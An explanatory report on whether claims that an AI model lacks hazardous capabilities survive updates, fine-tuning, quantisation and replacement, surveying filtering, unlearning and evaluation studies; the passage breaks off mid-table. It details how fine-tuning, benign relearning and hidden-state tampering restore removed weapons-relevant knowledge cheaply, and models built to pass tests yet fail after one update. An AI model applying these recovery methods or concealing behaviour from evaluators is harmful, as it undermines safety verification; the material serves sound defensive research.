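# Keeping capability-removal claims valid when an AI model is updated, fine-tuned or replaced

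## What a removal claim says and which model it describes

Large language models learn from text, some of which covers virology, chemical synthesis or ways of breaking into computers. A model that has learned enough of this material might help someone build a weapon. Most developers respond by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by placing filters around it. Some also make a removal claim, which is a statement that the model lacks a named hazardous capability because the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data or removed the knowledge afterwards.

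A regulator, a customer or an independent laboratory may want to check a removal claim. This verifier can test only one model at one time, and its verdict is a finding that the claim holds on stated tests at a stated date. Developers keep changing their models. They fix faults, train specialised versions, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware and eventually replace it. Whether the verdict still applies after such a change depends on how the developer removed the knowledge and on exactly what the verifier tested.

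### Why developers make the claim

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, and people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. A jailbreak cannot make a model use a capability it lacks, which is why Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing dangerous capabilities. The argument matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and switch off every filter the developer built around the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtered training data to justify releasing weights openly.

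Removal claims appeal to regulators because they allow a simpler argument. A developer may have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If the case rests on safeguards, the developer has to show that they will hold against whatever attackers think of. A case based on inability depends instead on showing that the model can't perform the task even when people try hard to make it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on filtered data to study how well the models' ignorance holds up. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, treats resistance to many kinds of tampering as evidence for a safety case based on inability.

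Developers have published little evidence for these claims. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind that study, complained in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that companies reporting data filtering did not describe their methods, the amount of data they removed or the measured effect on the model.

Removal claims suit only some unwanted behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of the documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

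### Three ways to produce such a model

The first is data filtering, in which the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of suspect terms from papers on dual-use biology. In their stricter version, they dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remainder. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless.

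Filtering pretraining data requires training a new model from scratch, and the classifier or word list will miss some of the material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared pairs of models trained with and without the filtered material. Accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The paper reports this as a 33 per cent reduction, because 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance disappeared. Two thirds of the model's measured advantage over guessing remained, so evidence that the data was filtered does not establish that the model lacks the capability.

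Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it further to remove what it has learned. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Let D be the training data, D_u the part to forget and D_r the rest. The unlearned model should behave like a model trained on D_r alone. Since retraining a large model just for the comparison is rarely feasible, developers approach the goal indirectly. A common method adjusts the weights to minimise

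L(D_r) − λ · L(D_u)

where L is the model's error in predicting a body of text and λ sets how hard to push. The model gets worse at hazardous text while its performance elsewhere, with luck, holds steady. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published alongside their benchmark, works on hidden states, the numbers a model computes between input and output. It pushes the hidden states that hazardous text produces in a random direction and holds the rest where they were.

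A developer can also confine the knowledge to particular weights and then delete them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge. Documents labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights. Those weights are switched off when the network trains on documents labelled safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because unlabelled hazardous documents still tend to change mostly the reserved weights.

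Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea by giving each hazardous subject its own module. They measure the knowledge that remains after removal with a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well. When they labelled only half the training data, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering (lower means less knowledge).

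Both of those methods require training from scratch, but the one in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". Jin and colleagues add new experts, steer hazardous material into them and remove them before release. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general-knowledge test by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge stays in the original weights, so they apply RMU lightly to clean it up. A developer's claim to have "deleted" the knowledge may therefore rest partly on unlearning, and a verifier should ask whether it does.

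### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Knowledge is absent when the model's weights don't contain it, and suppressed when they do but the model doesn't show it under ordinary prompting. A low test score can result from either. The difference matters when the model is later changed, because it would have to learn absent knowledge from scratch, whereas suppressed knowledge only has to be uncovered.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add a middle level between the two, where the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still partly recoverable. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one trained without the material, and conclude that none of the families of unlearning methods they reviewed achieves it. Their most telling evidence is an attack by Łucki and colleagues, who altered an unlearned model's hidden states as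 it ran, without changing its weights. The attack restored accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

Li and colleagues had themselves looked for hidden knowledge when testing an early version of their method. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the hidden states, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak text, which broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. These results were good evidence that the knowledge was gone, but a different attack later recovered such knowledge almost completely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes that this happens because the last stage of a model, which turns hidden states into words, can become insensitive to information that the earlier layers still encode.

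Researchers disagree about what counts as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay fixed. RMU meets that criterion, although the paper acknowledges that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, treats suppression as a legitimate and more practical aim because full removal is hard to guarantee. Either standard may be good enough for a model that nobody will retrain. A removal claim meant to hold after the next update needs the stricter definition used by Shankar and colleagues.

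The stricter sense is hard to check. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the subject, but no such model exists for real subjects. The paper therefore tests its method on invented authors, about whom no model can know anything. As a practical substitute, Roland and colleagues retrain each model briefly on a fixed sample of 512 passages from the removed subject and measure how much performance returns. A large gain from so little material suggests that the model still had the knowledge.

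Even a model that was never trained on a topic can have some ability in it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with certain topics left out. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on such stories, because predicting them mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. The gap widened in larger models trained on realistic subjects. Still, a model trained on no virology can apply general biology to a virology question, and a removal claim should not imply that it can't.

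### How a verifier tests the claim

The usual starting point is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. To test this substitute, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. The models they tried scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

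According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to build a working weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score in the mid-forties without knowing any biology. They made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, and the other scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. WMDP also doesn't test many skills that matter in practice, such as interpreting images or carrying out a long task with tools. To test those, a verifier needs expert-written tasks or exercises in which people try to get real help from the model.

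A verifier should then try to draw the capability out (elicitation). O'Brien and colleagues showed their models 16 worked examples before each question, searched for adversarial text, disturbed the hidden states, and retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology papers. Any successful attempt would be strong evidence against a claim, while failure is weaker evidence for it because it only shows that these methods, with this much effort, did not work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks and expect that others could do better.

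### What the artifact includes

A test score belongs to the exact thing that produced it, the artifact: one set of weights together with its numerical precision, adapters, tools and settings. A verifier who wants a verdict that someone else can interpret has to record at least the following:

- the weights, and in a modular model which modules were on (with the four subject modules that Roland and colleagues use, one file of weights can serve 16 different combinations of capabilities);
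- the precision, meaning how many bits store each weight;
- any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original ones;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text;
- tools, such as web search or the ability to run code;
- retrieval, meaning any system that fetches documents and places them in front of the model;
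- the reasoning budget, or how much the model may write out for itself before it answers.

The settings belong on the list because retrieval can let a system answer questions that the model couldn't answer from its weights alone. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and their filtered models did well on the questions when given the abstracts, even though the weights held no more knowledge than before.

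Commercial products bundle many of these parts. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that customers send prompts to through an API, with a fixed opening to the system prompt, filters on incoming requests and optional reasoning. A verifier who got a low score from such a product would not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter had blocked the question.

A well-formed verdict is therefore limited to the score that specific weights, run at a stated precision and with stated settings, got on a specific set of questions on a given date, and to the elicitation attempts that did not raise that score. Extending the finding to any other model or configuration requires further argument.

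### The March model and what came after it

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model with 7 billion weights, about the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The developer claims that the model cannot help with biological weapons. In March a verifier tests the 16-bit weights with the default system prompt and no adapters, tools or retrieval. The model scores close to chance on the stricter WMDP biology questions, even with elicitation, and the verifier rules in the developer's favour. By December four other models are in use.

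The first is a silent update, in which the developer has replaced the model behind its API without changing the name or telling anyone. Are customers still using the artifact that the verifier tested? If not, did the change affect the model's knowledge of hazardous biology?

The second is a medical fine-tune, a copy that the developer trained further on clinical notes and textbooks for use in hospitals. None of the new material is hazardous, but training on it may still have brought the model closer to the capability that the filtering kept out.

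The developer has also released a 4-bit version, which stores every weight with less precision so that the model fits on a laptop. This version had no further training. Would it get the same results on the March tests, including the attempts to elicit the removed capability?

The last model is the successor, a new model trained partly on text that the March model wrote and partly on text from another model whose training data nobody filtered. The developer describes the successor as the next version of a model with a favourable verdict. The open questions are whether hazardous knowledge reached the successor through the other model's text, and whether the March verdict is evidence about the successor at all.

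## How later fine-tuning brings removed knowledge back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on smaller, more specialised text. Hospitals and software firms do it to fit a general model to their own work, but it is also a reliable way to bring back a capability the developer has removed. How much training that takes depends on whether the developer made the model unlearn the knowledge or kept it out of the training data, and on how much of the removed material the new text contains.

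### Harmless text can undo unlearning

A model can recover unlearned knowledge when it is fine-tuned on text that doesn't contain that knowledge. Researchers call this benign relearning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier demonstrations. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions gave general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, and did not include the passage, but the fine-tuned model reproduced it. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 topics, then undid the unlearning by fine-tuning the model on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

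The new text in these experiments didn't contain the removed knowledge. A model can't learn the exact wording of a novel from a list of birthdays, so if the wording comes back after training on that list, it must have been in the weights all along. Benign relearning is therefore evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than absent.

The mechanism follows from how training works. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient of the model's error, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the error fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let w be the weights, η the size of the step, L_h the error on the harmless text and L_s the error on the suppressed answers. One step on the harmless text changes the weights from w to w − η∇L_h(w). To a first approximation, the error on the suppressed answers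 then changes by

−η ∇L_s(w) · ∇L_h(w)

If the gradients for the harmless text and the suppressed answers point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a training step on harmless text alone also lowers the error on the suppressed answers. Enough of these steps bring the answers back. If the gradients are at right angles, a step has almost no effect on the suppressed answers, and if they point in opposite directions, it suppresses them further.

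The suppressed answers can return quickly because most of what produces them is still in place. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that ordinary unlearning makes the relevant parts of the network dormant without erasing them. Dormant parts receive no gradient, so further unlearning can't change them, but later training can reactivate them. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why unlearning for longer often fails to help.

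### Sentence form and topic

Researchers first thought that recovery depended on the topic of the retraining texts. The BLUR benchmark sorted these texts into three levels of closeness to the unlearned subject, and recovery was strongest for the closest texts. Yoon and colleagues found two faults in this comparison. Models in BLUR were retrained for one pass through each set of texts, so larger sets gave them more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

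When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back the forgotten answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

They then tested a different explanation, that relearning depends on the form of the sentences. The experiment used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Starting from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned all of them, they unlearned ten authors and checked whether the model could still give those authors' full names. They compared two retraining sets:

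- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors.

The second set, the same-form questions, shares no people with the forgotten material but has nearly the same wording. Its similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first set, the same-author questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many single-character edits turn one sentence into another. It also recovered more names than the first set under all three unlearning methods in the experiment. With the simplest method, which just raises the model's error on the text to forget, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to stop the same-author questions from recovering any names, but the same-form questions restored them after a few updates. As the formula predicts, gradients from the same-form questions lay much closer to those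 from the forgotten questions.

The reason seems to be that unlearning had mostly suppressed the opening of each answer rather than the name. The answers to be forgotten all began with some version of "The full name of the author born in ... is", and the unlearned model had become very unlikely to produce those words. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening themselves, the model completed it with the correct name about 90 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the opening, and the model then goes on to produce the name. Paraphrasing the questions in many different ways before unlearning largely solved the problem. The same test then recovered 30 per cent of names after 25 unlearning steps and none after further steps.

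Hazardous knowledge doesn't come in such uniform sentences, so Yoon and colleagues also ran a test with the biology articles that accompany WMDP. They made a model unlearn the articles, chose a few paragraphs from a review of two enzymes, and rewrote key sentences, keeping the grammar but replacing the informative words with nonsense (one family of enzymes became "stalactites"). After about 24 steps of training on this nonsense, the model answered questions about the original paragraphs almost as well as before unlearning. Training on text that copied the form of the test questions had a much weaker effect.

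This result is striking, but the evidence is limited. The paper lists only five test questions, and the nonsense text still contained the abbreviated name of one of the enzymes, so it was not entirely off topic. The evidence shows that topic is a poor guide to which data is safe, though topic may still matter. This is still a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because rejecting training data about a forbidden subject may not be enough, and the company can hardly reject data just because its sentences look ordinary.

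In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) propose a theory of why later fine-tuning so easily reverses safety training, and it fits the findings above. They derive an equation for how the probability of acceptable answers changes at each step. One term is the effect of the new data. The other, called the rebound force, tends to undo earlier fine-tuning, and it is stronger when that fine-tuning produced a narrow range of answers. Varied training data should therefore make a change last longer, as paraphrasing did for unlearning. The theory deals with behaviour such as refusing requests, so it offers only an analogy for removed knowledge.

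### Sixteen steps

Someone who wants the knowledge back doesn't have to rely on harmless text. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well unlearning withstands deliberate attacks. They used eight unlearning methods, including RMU, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. They then tried eleven attacks, five that used only prompts and six that altered the model's hidden states or weights.

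The original model answered 70 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised no version above 39 per cent, but the strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight back to between 57 and 71 per cent. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps.

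The exception was a method called TAR, which reached only 36 per cent on biology under attack. However, TAR also removed most of the model's ability to hold a conversation. The TAR model scored 0.12 on a conversation test, where the original scored 0.78 and a random baseline scored 0.10.

For a verifier, the gap between the results of prompt attacks and tampering matters more than the final scores. One of the unlearned models scored 24 per cent when asked directly, 38 per cent under the best prompt attack and 71 per cent after tampering, which was slightly higher than the original model's score. A verifier who could only prompt the model would have seen a modest weakness, even though a few training steps could fully restore the removed knowledge.

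Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either the hazardous-subject papers or ordinary biology papers from the same benchmark and reported the average of the two results. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovery depended on training on the removed material.

Better unlearning may narrow the gap. Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments and found that almost every method raised the model's error on the target text, but retraining typically brought it straight back down. Their own method, MUDMAN, keeps a second copy of the model that constantly relearns the forbidden material. It uses this copy to work out what to unlearn, and discards any part of the update that would harm the model's other abilities. They report a 40 per cent improvement over TAR. But their largest model had only 1 billion weights, and they tuned every method against the same fixed amount of retraining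 they used to score it, so it is unknown how MUDMAN would do against a longer attack.

### Filtered models hold out for longer

Harmless text can improve a filtered model's performance on the removed subject only by teaching it something that happens to be useful for that subject, because the model has no suppressed answers to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on harmless text and, separately, on text from the removed subject. The harmless text was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After about 12,000 steps of training on it, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology had not changed. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states when it processes hazardous text.

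To test deliberate attempts to restore the removed knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 24,453 scientific documents from the removed subject, in two passes totalling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They made four such runs on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained only adapters. They report that earlier defences consistently failed within a few hundred steps, and that their filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training.

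These were base models without the instruction training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. A commercial model of the same size might behave differently.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage from the same kind of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trains models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. It compares filtering out whole documents with filtering out individual tokens. One version of token filtering lets the model read medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. A stricter version replaces the words with a blank marker.

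Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the strictest version left the model predicting medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering left it predicting as well as an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They also included a model that had learned medicine normally and unlearned it with RMU. At the largest size, the unlearned model recovered with

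- 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with filtered documents,
- 3 times fewer than the model that could read medical words but not learn to predict them, and
- 13 times fewer than the model with medical words blanked out.

The strictest filter removed far more capability than document filtering did, by a factor of more than 200 in equivalent computing power, but recovery took only about nine times as long. The size of the initial loss is therefore a poor measure of how long it will last. This was also true of the unlearned model, which began with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models but lost most of it almost at once.

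The 1.5-fold advantage of document filtering is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the experiments differ in several ways. O'Brien and colleagues tracked answers to exam questions and compared filtering with circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford trained models until text prediction fully recovered, removed a much broader subject and used smaller models. They also found that the advantage of filtering over unlearning grows with model size, which might account for part of the difference. Both studies found filtering more durable than unlearning, but a developer who claims a tenfold advantage should have to demonstrate it on the model in question.

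### Recovery costs in protein and genome models

Researchers can measure recovery more cleanly in biological models because they know exactly which sequences they removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing parts of proteins much as a language model learns to predict words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each with and without viral proteins in the training data. They could therefore define recovery precisely, as the point where a filtered model matches the unfiltered model of the same size.

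Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced performance on those proteins more in larger models. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored on agreement with laboratory measurements, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Filtering lowered scores on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but had no statistically significant effect in smaller models. Scores on other proteins barely changed.

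Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and measured how much computation recovery took, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations).

| Number of weights | To recover prediction of viral proteins (exaFLOPs) | To recover ranking of mutations (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
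| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during retraining. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At 4 US dollars an hour, that costs 47 to 79 dollars.

Even these figures overstate the compute needed for some of the proteins that matter most. The figures for predicting viral proteins come from a group of bacteria-infecting viruses and unclassified viruses. In the model with 650 million weights, the ability to predict proteins from viruses on the researchers' list of dangerous pathogens returned after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, roughly a third of the compute shown in the table.

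Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from each step of retraining but had a larger gap to close, so they needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. One possible reason for the difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much retraining a model a hundred times larger would need. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount could become a substantial obstacle, but they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same architecture.

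Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and ran it on the 7-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the model on one genus of viruses, leaving out one species, then measured how well it predicted that species. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on an H100, it predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. This would cost about 3 dollars at the price Maiwald and colleagues use.

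Recovery was much weaker when the missing viruses were more distantly related to those used for training. Wei and colleagues left out a genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps improved prediction of the missing genus by about 20 per cent, but it remained worse than prediction of harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that filtering out only some families of viruses did little harm to a model's predictions for the rest. In both kinds of model, much of the knowledge seems to be specific to particular groups of related viruses.

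Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours (roughly 116 dollars), raised its agreement with experiments from 0.034 to 0.164 on a mutation-ranking test for human viruses. Wei and colleagues note that this approaches the score of the original ESM-2, which had viral proteins in its training data. However, ESM-2 is a weak comparison because it does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

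The same study also found that fine-tuning was not always necessary. A simple statistical model trained on Evo 2's hidden states predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. The simple model learned from several thousand labelled examples of viral mutations, so some of the information came from the labels. But the hidden states were evidently still useful for the removed subject after filtering.

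Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a weaker recovery in Evo 2. After they fine-tuned it on 110 viral genomes, it scored 0.59 at identifying mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, though that virus was not in its training data. Guessing scores 0.5, and a purpose-built tool scores 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have scored without filtering, so it isn't clear how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

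### Is fifty dollars cheap?

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* that changes all the weights takes about 10 chip-hours and costs about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues present the same runs as evidence of state-of-the-art resistance to tampering. The estimate assumes that the reported 17 hours on two H200 chips covers all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be 170 dollars, which would hardly change the argument.

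A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs. That is close to the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs that the largest protein model needed.

The two readings differ because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other defences, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with an attacker's budget. A defence that lasts for thousands of steps is a large improvement on one that fails within a few hundred, but both step counts are trivial relative to that budget. O'Brien and colleagues concede most of this, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

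The cost of the training data remains in dispute. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than 200,000 dollars. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the 50-dollar estimate leaves this out. The omission is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public, but it may not be for the written knowledge behind a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues admit, however, that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to its effect on a model.

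The skill needed to recover removed knowledge could also change. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that filtering of biological models slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and that recovery has historically taken time and skill.

A developer who releases a filtered model's weights can fairly claim that an attacker would need suitable data and some competence to restore the capability, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that the attacker would need much money for computing.

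### Deliberate recovery and the medical fine-tune

Most of these experiments trained a model on the same material its developer had removed. They show what an attacker could do, but not what happens when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records. Those records may contain some of the removed material by accident, and nobody has measured how much.

The benign relearning results apply directly to ordinary fine-tuning, but only for models whose developers used unlearning. For filtered language models, the closest evidence is the WikiText experiment, in which none of the removed knowledge came back. Two experiments on biological models used data closer to the removed subject.

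As a control, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect bacteria, which its developers had never excluded from its training data. The model got no better at recognising the antibody-escaping mutations, but it predicted the sequences of 12 human viruses left out of all the fine-tuning slightly better than before. The researchers had first shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, and the fine-tuning may have repaired damage from that change.

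Maiwald and colleagues found more spillover when they fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its agreement with experiments on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead, so much of the gain probably came from learning the task rather than learning about viruses. That distinction may not matter to someone who wants to use the model, since it does the task better either way.

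A higher score on an exam-style test such as WMDP after further training doesn't always mean that a model has learned hazardous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by adding false information about hazardous biology to the last stage of training, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the text, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

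The medical fine-tune of the March model falls between these cases. The developer filtered the original training data, so the 16-step result for unlearned models doesn't apply, and fine-tuning on notes about fractures or blood pressure should restore no more of the removed knowledge than WikiText did. But medical textbooks have chapters on infectious disease, so the fine-tuning data could easily include text that the developer's filter would have removed, especially if that filter was a word list.

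The developer can find out by running the original filter on the medical data. If the data contained 300 million tokens and the filter flagged 2 per cent of them, the model would have trained on 6 million tokens of the kind once removed, about a fiftieth of the amount in the attack on *Deep Ignorance*. That suggests a small effect, but none of these studies tested such a mixture on a filtered language model, and the amount may not be all that matters. In Evo 2, a few steps of fine-tuning on close relatives of a missing virus had more effect than a thousand steps on distant ones. If language models behave similarly, a few chapters close to the hazardous subject could matter more than a large volume of general microbiology.

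If the filter flags almost nothing, the March verdict is still reasonable evidence about the medical version, though weaker than a direct test. If it flags whole chapters on dangerous viruses, the verifier should test the medical version itself. If the developer had relied on unlearning, even a clean result from the filter would offer little reassurance, because fine-tuning can restore an unlearned model's knowledge using text that no filter for hazardous biology would flag.

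## Why tests before an update cannot certify the model after it

Most evaluation assumes that a model won't change after it is tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence: developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can't guarantee anything about the model after its weights are updated. They also built language models that passed standard tests but failed them after a single training step on harmless text.

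### Two definitions and two theorems

The definitions start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an answer y that the model should not give. For a removal claim, O might pair questions about hazardous biology with their correct answers. Bakman and colleagues call a model f with weights θ "O-aligned" if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

The second definition adds one step of training on a dataset V, which may have nothing to do with O. If L is the model's error on V and α is the step size, the step moves the weights to

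θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

The model is "V-robust O-aligned" if it still avoids every forbidden pair with the updated weights θ⁺, for every step size α ≥ 0. This is a weak requirement because it covers only one update step, while ordinary fine-tuning takes hundreds or more.

The first theorem has two parts, which hold under mild conditions for any non-empty O and V:

- a model can be O-aligned without being V-robust O-aligned;
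- no black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can certify that a model is V-robust O-aligned.

The second part matters more to a verifier. For any robust model, there is a fragile one that gives the same answer to every possible question but produces a forbidden answer after one update step on V. A verifier therefore can't tell the two apart by asking more questions before the update.

The second theorem shows that a model that produces no forbidden pairs before an update can produce arbitrarily many afterwards. Bakman and colleagues state that, in a network whose hidden layer has h units, one step can release up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once. The amount of hidden behaviour can therefore grow in proportion to the network's width, and so with its number of parameters.

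### Why identical models can learn differently

A large network has more weights than it needs, so many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The proof uses this freedom in the last two layers, which it treats as a pair of matrices, f(x) = W2W1x. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W1 by AW1 and W2 by W2A⁻¹. The A and A⁻¹ cancel:

W2A⁻¹AW1x = W2W1x

Every answer stays the same, but the gradients change, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the size of the other.

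A model with two scalar weights, f(x) = w2·w1·x, is enough to show the effect. We train it on one point, x = 1, y = 1.1, with the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² and a step size of 0.1. The weights (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so both models have an error f(x) − y of −0.1 on the training point. The gradient for w1 is the error times w2, and the gradient for w2 is the error times w1.

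| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| f(1) before the step | 1 | 1 |
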